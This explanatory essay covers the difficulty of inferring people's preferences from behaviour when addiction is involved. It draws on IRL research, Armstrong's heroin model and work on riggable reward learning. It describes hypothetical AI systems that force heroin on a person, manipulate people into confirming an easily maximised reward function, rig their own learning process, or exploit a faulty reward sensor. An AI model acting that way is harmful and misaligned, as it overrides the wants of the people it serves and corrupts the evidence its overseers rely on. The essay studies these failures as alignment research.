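# Inferring what people want from what they do when addiction is involved

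## Why a heroin user's choices do not show what the user wants

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people want from what they do. Economists use it to estimate how much people value goods and policies, and computer scientists use it to give machines goals that match those of the people they serve. Every version requires an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions, and addiction puts that assumption in doubt.

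A person who buys heroin every day and says they wish to stop may want heroin, all things considered, and be getting it competently. In that case, they accept the expense and the danger, and their talk of stopping expresses something weaker, perhaps a wish that heroin were less expensive and less dangerous. Or the person may prefer a life without heroin, by their own standards, and buy it anyway, against their own interest. Or the drug may have changed what the person wants, so that someone who had no desire for heroin before the first dose now has a strong one.

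The right help depends on which of these accounts is true. A person who wants heroin and pursues it well benefits from a safer or cheaper supply and is harmed by obstacles. A person who buys against their own interest benefits from obstacles, or from treatment that weakens the pull. If the drug changed what the person wants, a helper must first decide whether to serve the wants the person had before the first dose, has now, or would have after recovery. Some measures, such as clean needles, are useful on any of these accounts, so the helper does not always have to choose. But cutting off the supply helps the person who buys against their own interest and harms the person who wants heroin, and both have the same purchase history.

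A heroin user's statement that they want to stop does not by itself establish what the user wants, because making the statement is also behavior. An observer who doubts that buying heroin reflects what the user wants needs a reason to trust the user's words more.

### Reward, policy and planner

A utility function scores outcomes by how much a person wants them. In formal models of action over time, researchers usually score states and actions, such as being in withdrawal or buying a dose, and call the function a reward function, written R. A policy, written π, describes what the person does in every situation. A purchase history is only a sample from the policy, which also covers what the person would do if the price doubled or a clinic had a free bed.

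*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a planner, p, as whatever turns what a person wants (the reward function, R) into what they do (the policy, π), so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy form a planner-reward pair, which is one candidate explanation of the behaviour. If someone buys heroin every day, one candidate is a competent planner with a reward function that scores heroin high. Another is a planner that makes the person give in to craving, with a reward function that scores heroin low.

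This scheme handles changed wants less well. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, a state can encode a person's whole history, so a modeller can write one fixed reward function that scores heroin low for a novice and high for a habitual user. The model then represents a person whose wants the drug changed as someone who competently pursues what they want. It does not address whether a helper should go by the novice's scores or the habitual user's.

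### Revealed preference and inverse reinforcement learning

Economists have long had a way to avoid the planner. In 1948 Paul Samuelson set out the theory of consumption in terms of revealed preference. If a buyer could have afforded one bundle of goods but took another, the economist records a preference for the one taken. Afriat's theorem makes this testable by giving the conditions under which a finite list of prices and purchases is consistent with the buyer maximising some utility function.

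A heroin user with steady habits might well pass such a consistency test, because a compulsion can be perfectly consistent. Passing shows that some utility function fits the purchases, but not that the function describes what the user wants. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that revealed preference is often a tolerable approximation, but object that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that a person wanted to fail.

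Computer scientists also study this problem, under the name inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the machine learns a policy that scores well on it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, reversed this by extracting the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and computational work, recount two motives for doing so, which were to model how people and animals learn and to give an artificial agent a reward function with which it could act well in some domain. The two traditions are close enough that Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, treats Afriat's theorem as part of IRL.

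Ng and Russell found that even when an agent never errs, many reward functions make its policy optimal. A reward function that scores everything at zero, for example, makes every policy optimal. As a heuristic, they proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. They assumed a perfect planner, so only the reward function was uncertain, but with a heroin user the planner is uncertain too.

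### The two usual assumptions, with numbers

The simplest assumption about the planner is optimal choice, which means the person always takes the action with the highest value. Value includes the immediate reward and everything expected to follow from the action. If buying heroin has a value of 2 each day and not buying has a value of 1, an optimal chooser buys every day.

Real people are less regular, and so most researchers allow for noise. Under Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality, a person takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

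P(buy) = exp(β × 2) / [exp(β × 2) + exp(β × 1)]

The number β is the rationality constant. At β = 0 the person picks at random and buys half the time. At β = 1 the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. At β = 5 it gives 99.3%, and as β grows the choices approach the optimal ones. Larger mistakes are rarer than smaller ones. With β at 1, a person buys on 27% of days if buying is worse by one unit, and on fewer than 5% if it is worse by three.

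An observer uses the formula in reverse to infer values from choices. Suppose the person buys heroin on 95 days out of 100. The natural logarithm of 95/5 is 2.94, and this must equal β times the difference in value between buying and not buying. If β is 1, buying is worth 2.94 units more than not buying; if β is 0.5, it is worth 5.89 units more. The purchases determine only the product, so the observer can't work out β and the difference in value separately. For every positive β, the observer will conclude that the person values the more frequent choice more.

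*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists the three most common behavioural models in IRL as optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation. The last two lead to the same kind of exponential rule. Economists also use that rule but interpret it differently. Rawat and Rust explain that in economists' models the person always chooses the best option, and choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that affects them. When the daily buyer skips a day, a computer scientist may attribute it to a slip and an economist to an unrecorded reason, but neither explanation allows for a person who usually does the thing they value less.

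The Boltzmann rule allows for error, but it doesn't describe a person of limited abilities either. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent would have to know the exact value of every action. Errors enter only at the last step, when the person acts.

The assumption can work well for prediction. Rawat and Rust cite a study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh in which a model of this kind correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back for testing. But a taxi driver's usual route is probably a fair guide to the route the driver prefers, while it is disputed whether a heroin user's choices show what the user wants.

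### The likelihood equation

Probability theory gives an exact form to what is missing. An observer who wants to compare reward functions needs to know how probable the observed policy would be under each of them. Armstrong and Mindermann write this likelihood as

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The left side is the probability that a person with reward function R would follow policy π. The sign Σₚ means a sum over all possible planners. The term P(π | R, p) is the probability of the policy given the reward function and a particular planner. In this setting a planner always returns one policy for each reward function, so this term is 1 if p turns R into π and 0 if it does not. P(p) is the prior over rationality, which is the probability the observer gives each planner before seeing any behaviour.

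The middle term is always 1 or 0, so the sum is the total of P(p) over the planners that turn R into π. Without P(p), the left side is undefined.

An example with two possible planners shows how much the inference depends on what we assume about how the person makes choices. A competent planner buys heroin only if the reward function favours it, while a craving-driven planner buys heroin whatever the reward function. Let q be the prior probability that the planner is competent and 1 − q the prior probability that it is craving-driven. We observe the person buying heroin every day. If the person wants heroin, both planners produce this policy, so its likelihood is q + (1 − q) = 1. If the person does not want heroin, only the craving-driven planner produces it, so its likelihood is 1 − q.

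Two observers can see the same purchases, start from even odds and calculate correctly, yet reach different conclusions because they assume different values of q. With q at 0.9, the behaviour is ten times as likely for a person who wants heroin as for one who does not, and the observer ends up 91% confident that the person wants it. With q at 0.2, the behaviour is only 1.25 times as likely, and the observer ends up 56% confident.

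More observation would not settle what the user wants. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the entire policy and can predict every act, yet they prove that for any reward function and any policy, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. The equation also simplifies by using P(p) instead of P(p | R), which treats how well someone chooses as independent of what they want. Heroin may affect both, and an observer who allows for that has to make even more assumptions in advance.

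### Why addiction is harder than random error

If people's mistakes were random, an observer could wait for them to average out. Suppose not buying heroin is worth one unit more to a person than buying it, and the person errs exactly as the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 describes. They buy on about 27 days in 100. The observer compares this hypothesis with the reverse, that buying is worth one unit more than not buying. Each purchase multiplies the odds that the person prefers to buy by 2.72, and each day without a purchase divides them by 2.72. After 100 days, the odds are roughly 10²⁰ to 1 that the person prefers not to buy, which is correct.

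If the person still prefers not to use heroin but a steady craving raises their purchases to nine days in ten, an observer who assumes that errors are random will put the odds that the person wants heroin at about 3,000 to 1 after ten days and at more than 10³⁴ to 1 after 100 days. More evidence makes the observer more certain of something false, because random error can't explain a choice that keeps recurring, and the only other explanation the model allows is that the person values it.

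The harm a habit does makes the problem worse. Under the Boltzmann rule, people rarely make very harmful mistakes, so the more a person would gain by stopping, the less the observer can explain the purchases as mistakes. If a habit persists while ruining someone's life, the observer therefore infers an especially strong preference for it.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) worry that a model might accurately predict the behavior of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit, yet fail to identify what that person values. They are concerned with choices that depart from a person's preferences because of lasting causes, such as false beliefs or present bias (the extra weight people give to immediate outcomes), which push those choices in the same direction every time.

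Adjusting how much noise the model assumes in a user's choices does not help. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes how researchers who train AI models on human judgements have varied β, which sets the amount of noise, by the kind of feedback or the expertise of the person giving it. A lower β, meaning more noise, makes each purchase by a daily buyer weaker evidence that the buyer wants heroin, but the model still counts it as evidence for that conclusion.

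Some experiments support the worry, though all of them used simulated people. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, gave artificial agents known reward functions and known biases, then tried to recover the reward functions from the agents' behaviour. When they treated a systematically biased agent as merely noisy, the result could be worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial guess. One agent could look only a few steps ahead, so it headed for a small reward nearby when a larger one lay beyond its horizon. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the agent valued the small reward nearly as much as the large one, or more. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so there is nothing to check the inferred one against. The same problem applies to inferring what a heroin user wants.

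Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved a more hopeful result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. If the probabilities of a person's choices respond to the reward function in a suitably regular way, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the gap between the assumed model of the person and the person's real behaviour. A slightly wrong model then causes limited error. But the gap is wide for someone who would rather not buy heroin and buys it on nine days in ten, because the Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicted purchases on 27% of days. The guarantee weakens as the gap grows, so it offers little protection in this case.

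## Thought experiments: the forced heroin model and the smoker

An observer who only watches a heroin user can draw a wrong conclusion, but an AI that acts on its conclusions can also change the person it is studying. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute built a small model of this danger, the *Heroin model*. Its AI starts with a sensible view of heroin. It leaves a person alone while it can't predict their behavior, but forces heroin on them once it can predict them perfectly.

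### The model and its numbers

The AI can either force heroin on a person (F) or not (not-F). The person then seeks heroin strongly, seeks it, stays indifferent, avoids it, or avoids it strongly. These responses have almost no utility in themselves and matter only because they reveal what the person prefers. Armstrong stipulates that the person desperately seeks more heroin if the AI forces it on them, and moderately avoids it if the AI doesn't.

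The AI does not know the person's utility function, so it assigns probabilities to many candidates. Five are simple, running from U(++), a strong preference for heroin, through U(0), indifference, to U(−−), a strong preference for avoiding it. Others depend on whether the AI has forced heroin on the person. Under U(++,−), for example, the person strongly prefers heroin if the AI has forced it on them and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise. There are 25 such pairs, but five of them duplicate the simple functions, as U(++,++) does U(++), so only 20 are new. The AI also assumes that the person is rational, so each utility function implies exactly one response to each of the AI's actions.

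Four of the candidates are enough to follow the argument:

| Utility function | Value of F | Value of not-F | Response if forced | Response if not forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U(−−) | −2 | 2 | avoids strongly | avoids strongly |
| U(−) | −1 | 1 | avoids | avoids |
| U(++) | 2 | −2 | seeks strongly | seeks strongly |
| U(++,−) | 2 | 1 | seeks strongly | avoids |

At first the AI has a vague idea that people think heroin is bad, and it favours simple utility functions. Armstrong represents this by giving U(−−) and U(−) a probability of 0.45 each, which leaves 0.1 for everything else. Suppose all 0.1 went to U(++), the candidate most favourable to forcing the drug. The expected utility of F would be 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15, and that of not-F would be 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15. Since some of the 0.1 belongs to less favourable candidates, the real figures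 are below −1.15 for F and above 1.15 for not-F, so the AI leaves the person alone.

Now suppose that, before it acts and without drugging anyone, the AI learns how people would behave with and without an injection. The person avoids heroin without an injection but would stop avoiding it after one. A rational person with U(−−) or U(−) would avoid heroin even after an injection, and a rational person with U(++) would seek it even without one. Only U(++,−) predicts both responses, so its probability rises to 1, however small it was before. Under that function, F is worth 2 and not-F is worth 1, so the AI forces heroin on the person.

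### Why better prediction made the decision worse

The AI went wrong because it assumed that people are rational, even though everything it learned was true. No observation can correct this assumption, because a complicated enough utility function makes any behaviour rational. An AI that keeps the assumption has to account for each new fact by changing its estimate of what the person wants. Its initial belief that heroin is bad protected the person only until it learned more.

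Armstrong's own diagnosis in the *Heroin model* is that the injection overwrites what the person wants, so anyone would seek heroin desperately afterwards, whatever their utility function. An AI that assumed this would learn nothing from the behaviour of people it had drugged, but it would still learn from how people behave when left alone. Their moderate avoidance rules out U(−−) and leaves U(−) with at least 0.45 of the remaining 0.55 probability, or 82%. Even if U(++,−) had the other 18%, F would be worth about −0.45 and not-F 1, so an AI with the same facts would leave the person alone.

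*Biased reward-learning in CIRL* questions whether a stronger preference for simple explanations would exclude odd functions like U(++,−). A forcibly drugged person can look like someone who maximises the stimulation of their opioid receptors, and that explanation is far simpler than any account of an ordinary human being. Armstrong and Mindermann later proved a more general result about simplicity.

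### What the forced branch is worth

After a forced injection, a person can only choose how to respond, so their choices show what they prefer given the injection but not whether they wanted it. A commenter on the *Heroin model* therefore objected that the AI cannot distinguish a conditional utility function from a copy with 1,000 subtracted from the branch where the injection is forced.

Subtracting a much smaller number, 4, from the forced branch of U(++,−) is enough to change the AI's decision. The new function still predicts that the person seeks heroin after an injection and avoids it otherwise. But F is now worth −2 and not-F is still worth 1, so the AI does not force the drug. The decision in Armstrong's model therefore depends on a scoring convention that the person's behaviour doesn't support.

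Armstrong agreed that comparing utility functions requires normalisation, a rule that puts them on a common scale. He said he had taken the strength of the person's drug-seeking as evidence of how large the reward was. The commenter asked why desperate seeking should show that having heroin is very good, when it could equally show that lacking it is very bad. Armstrong conceded that this was a good point.

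Another commenter described a drug for which the difference is decisive. Its only effect is to relieve its own severe withdrawal symptoms. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary life scores 0 and untreated withdrawal scores −10, and that each dose stops the withdrawal but obtaining it lowers the score by 1. Someone who has never had the drug has no reason to take it. Once exposed, they gain 9 by taking it and will go to great lengths to get it, but they end up at −1, worse off than if they had never been exposed.

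This person is rational throughout, so the AI is right to assume rationality. Yet an AI that takes strong drug-seeking as a sign of high utility would still force the drug on them. Armstrong had blamed the false assumption of rationality, but a mistake about what cravings measure is enough to cause the bad decision. A craving may show how much better it is to have the drug than to go without, but not how good it is to be someone who needs it.

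The first commenter proposed looking at what people do to cause or prevent the event. Someone who bars the door against the AI shows that they prefer not-F. If a person never tries to influence the event either way, the AI should score the two branches equally and will have no incentive to cause it. This is sensible, and most people would resist a forced injection. But the person in Armstrong's model has no chance to act before the AI does, so they can't provide this evidence. The proposal also assumes that people's efforts reflect what they want, but the original question is whether a habitual user's trip to a dealer shows a preference for the dose.

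The commenter also disputed Armstrong's claim that the AI was making the person's preferences easier to satisfy, pointing out that addicts might demand twice as much heroin as the AI could provide. Armstrong answered that a single desire for heroin is still easier to satisfy than preferences about art and meaning, and that the injection was only a first step. The AI could next offer a dose to anyone who agreed that their true reward function was r. If it treated their agreement as rational, it could confirm any r it chose.

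### Whether a Bayesian agent would force the drug

Armstrong first made the argument without a formal model, in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). He warned that a machine able to predict and manipulate people could make them confirm whichever reward function was easiest to maximise. He was criticising cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a person and a machine pursue the same reward function but only the person knows what it is.

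Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, replied with a counterexample. In it, the AI thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin, which would make a dose worth 5 to them, and a 60% chance that they dislike it, which would make it worth −5. The AI also believes that the person will report their taste correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have had heroin. The expected value of giving heroin is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1, and the value of withholding it is 0. The AI expects to learn as much from the person's answer either way, so it has no reason to give the drug.

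Taylor's AI is safe partly because it is wrong about heroin. It predicts that a drugged person will say they like the drug only 44% of the time. Armstrong replied that his AI correctly predicts what a drugged person would say. It concludes that the person likes heroin only if someone forces it on them.

Paul Christiano, who also works on AI safety, said that he could not construct any Bayesian agent that would behave this way if the person's preferences were fixed before the AI first acted. An AI that treats a statement as evidence of a fixed preference must believe that its own actions do not affect the statement, so it has no motive to influence what the person says. In reply, Armstrong imagined threatening someone with a gun and asking them to report that they are maximally happy. An AI that assumes people are rational would conclude that people really like being threatened this way, and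 would not think it had influenced anyone.

Christiano's argument works if preferences are not allowed to depend on what the AI does. Armstrong's U(++,−) is also fixed in advance, but it includes a condition about the AI's actions that makes the injection attractive. Forbidding such conditions doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary preferences often include them.

Some wants that an AI creates are harmless. One comment on the heroin model describes an AI that gives someone a single sock, which leads the person to look for another. This formally matches the heroin case, since the AI's act creates a new want, but few people would object to the gift. In the same discussion, Armstrong noted that "heroin replaces what the person wants" and "the person has a composite utility function where heroin is concerned" predict the same behaviour, so the choice between them depends on the observer's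 prior over rationality.

Armstrong returned to the problem in 2020, in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, after the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that the reward function in a CIRL game stays fixed, so a person cannot dislike heroin at the start of a game and want it later in the same game. Armstrong pointed out that people want food when they are hungry and not when they are full, and that a fixed reward function can describe this.

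He also imagined a person who feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries, but who would like them more than any other food after a few tries. It seems fine for an AI to talk this person into trying them. If we replace strawberries with heroin, it is not fine, even though the AI would be changing a preference in both cases. A sufficiently powerful AI might also see little difference between persuading someone and forcing them. Shah replied that he had only claimed that an AI playing such a game optimally would not rig its learning relative to its own starting beliefs. He agreed that an AI would probably be unsafe if it drew its conclusions by assuming that humans are rational.

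### Bob the smoker

The heroin model depends on an AI that interferes, but the same uncertainty arises without interference. In 2017 Steinhardt and Evans described Bob, a long-term smoker who would continue smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed. He may be in denial about the health effects, or he may think he would inevitably start again. They argue that an AI assisting Bob should not promote his habit by, for example, offering him cigarettes at random moments. They do not consider this paternalism, because the AI would be acting on Bob's values, not someone else's.

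A false theory of what someone values will often fail in a new situation. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. But if a shortcut to the goal appears, the person will take it, while the system will predict that they carry on with the task.

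There may be no such situation for Bob. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of imagined circumstances, including the one in which a cure exists. Steinhardt and Evans therefore claim that even unlimited data from random counterfactual scenarios would not lead standard IRL algorithms to his true values. People decide between the two theories using their experience of addiction and their understanding of other people, which are hard to turn into formal assumptions.

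The claim is most convincing for algorithms that assume people know the relevant facts and make only random mistakes. A method that also models beliefs could do better with some versions of Bob. For example, he may refuse treatment because he expects to relapse. If he would quit once convinced that the cure was permanent, a false belief would explain much of his smoking.

But Bob might keep smoking in every scenario, even with accurate beliefs. Then nothing he does would suggest that he does not value smoking, and it would be reasonable to ask what could make it true that he doesn't. One reader of the essay suggested that people like Bob prefer to smoke and only believe that they prefer not to. Steinhardt and Evans mention a possible answer, which is to trust the choices people make after they have thought at length, consulted experts or tried the options. If Bob would choose to quit after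 a month of reflection, that would be evidence about his values, but someone would still have to decide that this choice counts for more than the thousands of times he chose to smoke.

A programmer makes a similar decision even earlier, when choosing what to count as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a pilot who is attacked and hits back by reflex. It is unclear whether the blow reflects the pilot's values, and an algorithm cannot learn the answer from recordings, because they do not show the pilot's mental processes. An observer would have the same difficulty with a cigarette that Bob lights without thinking.

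### Measuring override by regret

Most people would say that the AI in the heroin model overrides what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann formally define this kind of overriding in an appendix to their paper. They add a switch to the person's world. When the switch is off, the person follows their ordinary policy, which we assume for now serves their reward function perfectly. If the AI turns the switch on, the person follows a policy that perfectly serves a different reward function chosen by the AI, such as one that rewards only heroin.

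One explanation of the person's behaviour is that they are rational throughout and have a "twisted" reward function, which gives reward for satisfying their ordinary wants when the switch is off and for taking heroin when it is on. This is U(++,−) in another form. A second explanation is that their wants never changed, and the switch stopped their planner from acting on those wants. Armstrong and Mindermann also allow for a coincidence, where the switch disables the planner but the person happens to keep doing what the twisted function rewards. All three explanations predict the same actions.

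They then define overriding in terms of regret, which is how much value a person loses, by a given reward function, by not following the best available policy. An AI overrides a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their own policy leads to high regret. Suppose a person has 100 days left to live, and each day can score at most 1. Ordinary wants are hard to satisfy, so the best available policy would score only 10 by their original reward function, while 100 days of seeking heroin would score 1. The injection causes a regret of 9, so it overrides that reward function.

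However, the injected person is doing what they should according to the twisted reward function, and their policy causes no regret. The definition therefore describes overriding only once someone has decided what the person wants, so it cannot help an observer decide that.

An AI that is unsure of the person's reward function may expect to gain by overriding it. Let ε be the probability it gives to the twisted function. If it leaves the person alone, it expects 10 whichever function is correct, because the two agree while the switch is off. If it turns the person into a heroin seeker who gets a full score every day, it expects

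100 × ε + 1 × (1 − ε)

which is more than 10 once ε exceeds about 9%. The AI can also look for a new want that does less damage to the old ones. If the person's changed life would still score 9.5 by their original reward function, an ε of 0.6% is enough. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is worth believing in God even if God is unlikely to exist, because the promised reward is so large.

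If the person is not fully rational, the AI can gain without any such gamble by using the switch to make them pursue their own reward function perfectly. Someone who would rather not use heroin but buys it every day would immediately stop. The definition does not count this as overriding, since it reduces the person's regret to zero. But it would count leaving them as they are, because it has no natural neutral point and treats a failure to make someone perfectly rational as an override. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. This gap matters a great deal for a heroin user, because the definition ignores whether they consented to the cure.

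### Agents that influence what they learn

The AI may also be able to affect the evidence it uses to learn a reward function. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while already acting on it. In one example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on a parent's advice. The banker's reward function is easier to satisfy and yields 10, while the doctor's yields 1.

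If the child knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father will say "doctor", they can choose their own reward function by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable, because the agent's policy changes which reward function it should expect, on average, to learn. If the parents always agree, the child can only discover an answer that is already settled, and the process is uninfluenceable. Other processes fall in between, because the agent cannot shift them on average but can still manipulate them. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess match, and the agent is meant to win with whichever colour it gets. If it can swap the two goals before the toss, each goal remains equally likely, but the agent will now be rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

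Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process leads to the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable one. They also prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty, meaning it never chooses a policy that is sure to do worse by every reward function it might learn. If the process is riggable, some relabelling of the reward functions always makes the agent do this. For example, if the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, they still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 they would get as a doctor. But asking her leaves them a point worse off whichever career is right.

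Simulations on a small grid showed related failures. In one, an agent knew both parents would say "doctor", so it avoided asking either of them. It therefore still counted as undecided and went for the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9. Under the correct reward function, it scored −0.1 but could have scored 0.9.

Armstrong and colleagues propose that the agent learn from what would have happened without its influence. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone will write on a note and put in an envelope in an hour, it can write the note itself. It gains nothing by tampering if it is told instead to maximise what the person would have written if no one had switched the agent on. They warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This concern extends to chatbots trained on user approval.

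These theorems do not rule out what happens in the heroin model. Once the AI is certain of U(++,−), nothing it does will change that belief, so its learning is uninfluenceable, but it still forces heroin on the person. The envelope remedy would help if the AI inferred what the person wants from how they behave when left alone, because that person avoids heroin. It would help less with someone who was already using heroin every day before the AI existed. Without the AI, that person would have bought heroin, and the AI would still have to work out whether they wanted it.

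## Proofs that behaviour and simplicity do not settle the matter

An AI that never interferes with a heroin user may be unable to tell whether the user wants heroin, even if it knows what the user would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in one line, and the proof is hard to dispute. They also concluded that the AI could not settle the matter by preferring simple explanations, as scientists do. That conclusion rests partly on a proof and partly on an argument that other researchers have challenged.

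### Any reward function fits any behaviour

For any reward function R and any policy π, some planner p maps R to π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π. For example, if a heroin user would buy heroin every day no matter what they wanted, their buying it every day is compatible with their wanting anything.

Armstrong and Mindermann add the converse that any planner able to produce the observed policy will do so under some reward function. An observer who assumes the user is competent will find a reward function that scores heroin high, and an observer who assumes the user always picks the worst option will find one that scores it low. Neither will ever see anything that contradicts their assumption.

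Researchers in IRL already knew of other ambiguities. Doubling every score in a reward function does not change any choice, but this ambiguity is harmless because the person's order of preference stays the same. Sometimes two reward functions make the same actions optimal in one environment and different actions optimal in another, and an observer can tell them apart by watching an optimal agent in both. But the ambiguity about the planner can remain however many environments the observer sees, because a planner that ignores rewards can reproduce whatever the user does in each one.

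The theorem allows the planner p to be any function from reward functions to policies, and many such functions describe no real person. One, for example, produces the same behaviour whatever the person wants. An observer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by excluding such planners, but the user's behaviour gives no grounds for doing so, since the excluded planners predict it perfectly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as showing that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour alone. That is accurate as long as "alone" means without any assumption about how people choose.

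### What the ambiguity costs an AI that has to act

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents whose reward signal is wrong in some situations, such as a household robot that gets the maximum reward for standing in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. They proved that with no limits on how the signal could be wrong, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann carried this bound over to preference inference, where an unknown planner distorts the evidence of what a person wants, much as the faulty sensor distorts the robot's rewards.

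The proof pairs each hypothesis with its reverse. Suppose an AI decides on each of 100 days whether a heroin user gets heroin. If the user wants heroin, a day with it is worth 1 and a day without it is worth 0. The reverse hypothesis swaps these values, and both hypotheses fit the user's behaviour equally well. An AI that provides heroin on x days scores x if the user wants it and 100 − x if they do not. The best possible score is 100 either way, so its regret is 100 − x in the first case and x in the second. These add up to 100, so at least one is 50 or more. An AI that always provides heroin, or never does, could have a regret of 100.

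Providing heroin every other day limits the loss to 50. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar two-state example, in which no policy does better than alternating between the states, and alternating loses half the attainable value whichever reward function is correct. Few doctors would treat a heroin user this way, and neither would an AI with a firm view about which hypothesis is more likely. If it is 90% confident that the user does not want heroin, it expects to score 90 by never providing it and only 50 by alternating. The bound concerns the worst case, so an AI can still do well on average, but its 90% confidence has to come from something other than the user's behaviour.

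The AI can't avoid the problem by declining to choose. Everitt and colleagues point out that if their robot leaves the shower and bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes might be the false one. Similarly, an AI that leaves a user to their dealer does well only if the user wants heroin. Everitt and colleagues found their theorem unsurprising, since an agent that allows for every possible error has no reason to connect the signal with the true reward. They took it as a reason to specify the connection. When Armstrong and Mindermann submitted a draft to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, a reviewer saw little new in their version of the bound and advised them to emphasise their result about simplicity instead.

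A reward function that is almost right can also be dangerous if the AI is powerful enough. Cross and colleagues imagine a railway junction with four possible outcomes. People score three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. An AI that agrees with people about the first three but scores the crash at 1 will cause the crash if it can. They prove that when people consider no outcome perfect, any test that tolerates an error about even one outcome will let some AI of this kind pass. They do not show how likely such an AI is to arise.

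### Simplicity and the degenerate pairs

Scientists face a similar problem whenever they draw a curve through a set of points, because infinitely many curves would fit. They usually choose a simple one, following Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A short program can print a million zeros, so they have low complexity, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. An observer can turn this measure into a prior by, for example, halving the probability of an explanation for every extra bit in its description.

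A hypothetical heroin user is always either in withdrawal or well. They buy heroin in withdrawal and abstain when well. Many people would say that this user prefers to abstain but gives in to withdrawal. The table lists this explanation, called the sensible pair, and four others that produce exactly the same behaviour.

| Pair | Scores in withdrawal (buy / abstain) | Scores when well (buy / abstain) | How the planner chooses |
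|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | −1 / 1 | −1 / 1 | Takes the higher score when well; buys in withdrawal whatever the scores |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Ignores the scores and follows the policy |
| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Takes the higher immediate score |
| Anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Takes the lower immediate score |
| Sensible, negated | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 | Takes the lower score when well; buys in withdrawal whatever the scores |

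Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. The indifferent pair describes a person who wants nothing and follows a routine. The greedy pair describes someone whose only wish is to do what they already do. The anti-greedy pair describes someone who always does what they hate most. Negating a planner means reversing the sign of every score before the planner uses it, so negating both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged. Negating both parts of the sensible pair gives a person who wants heroin all the time but perversely fails to buy it when well.

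An AI that made the user's decisions would act very differently depending on which explanation it used. Under the sensible pair, it would have the user abstain in both states. Under the indifferent pair, it would have no reason to do anything. Under the greedy pair, it would preserve the habit exactly. Under the anti-greedy pair, it would have the user abstain in withdrawal and buy heroin when well. Under the negated pair, it would provide heroin in both states. If the sensible pair is correct and half of the decisions occur in withdrawal, an AI using that pair scores 1 per decision. An AI using the greedy or anti-greedy pair averages 0, and one using the negated pair averages −1, the lowest possible score.

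The proof that degenerate pairs are simple builds them from other explanations. Suppose the simplest planner-reward pair that fits a person's behaviour takes a million bits to describe. A program can run that planner on that reward function to get the policy, then add a short instruction such as "follow this policy and ignore all rewards" or "give a reward of 1 for any action that follows this policy". If the instruction takes 100 bits, the degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits. No explanation, however sensible, can therefore be more than 100 bits simpler than this degenerate one. The same method shows that negating both the planner and the reward function in a sensible pair adds little to its length.

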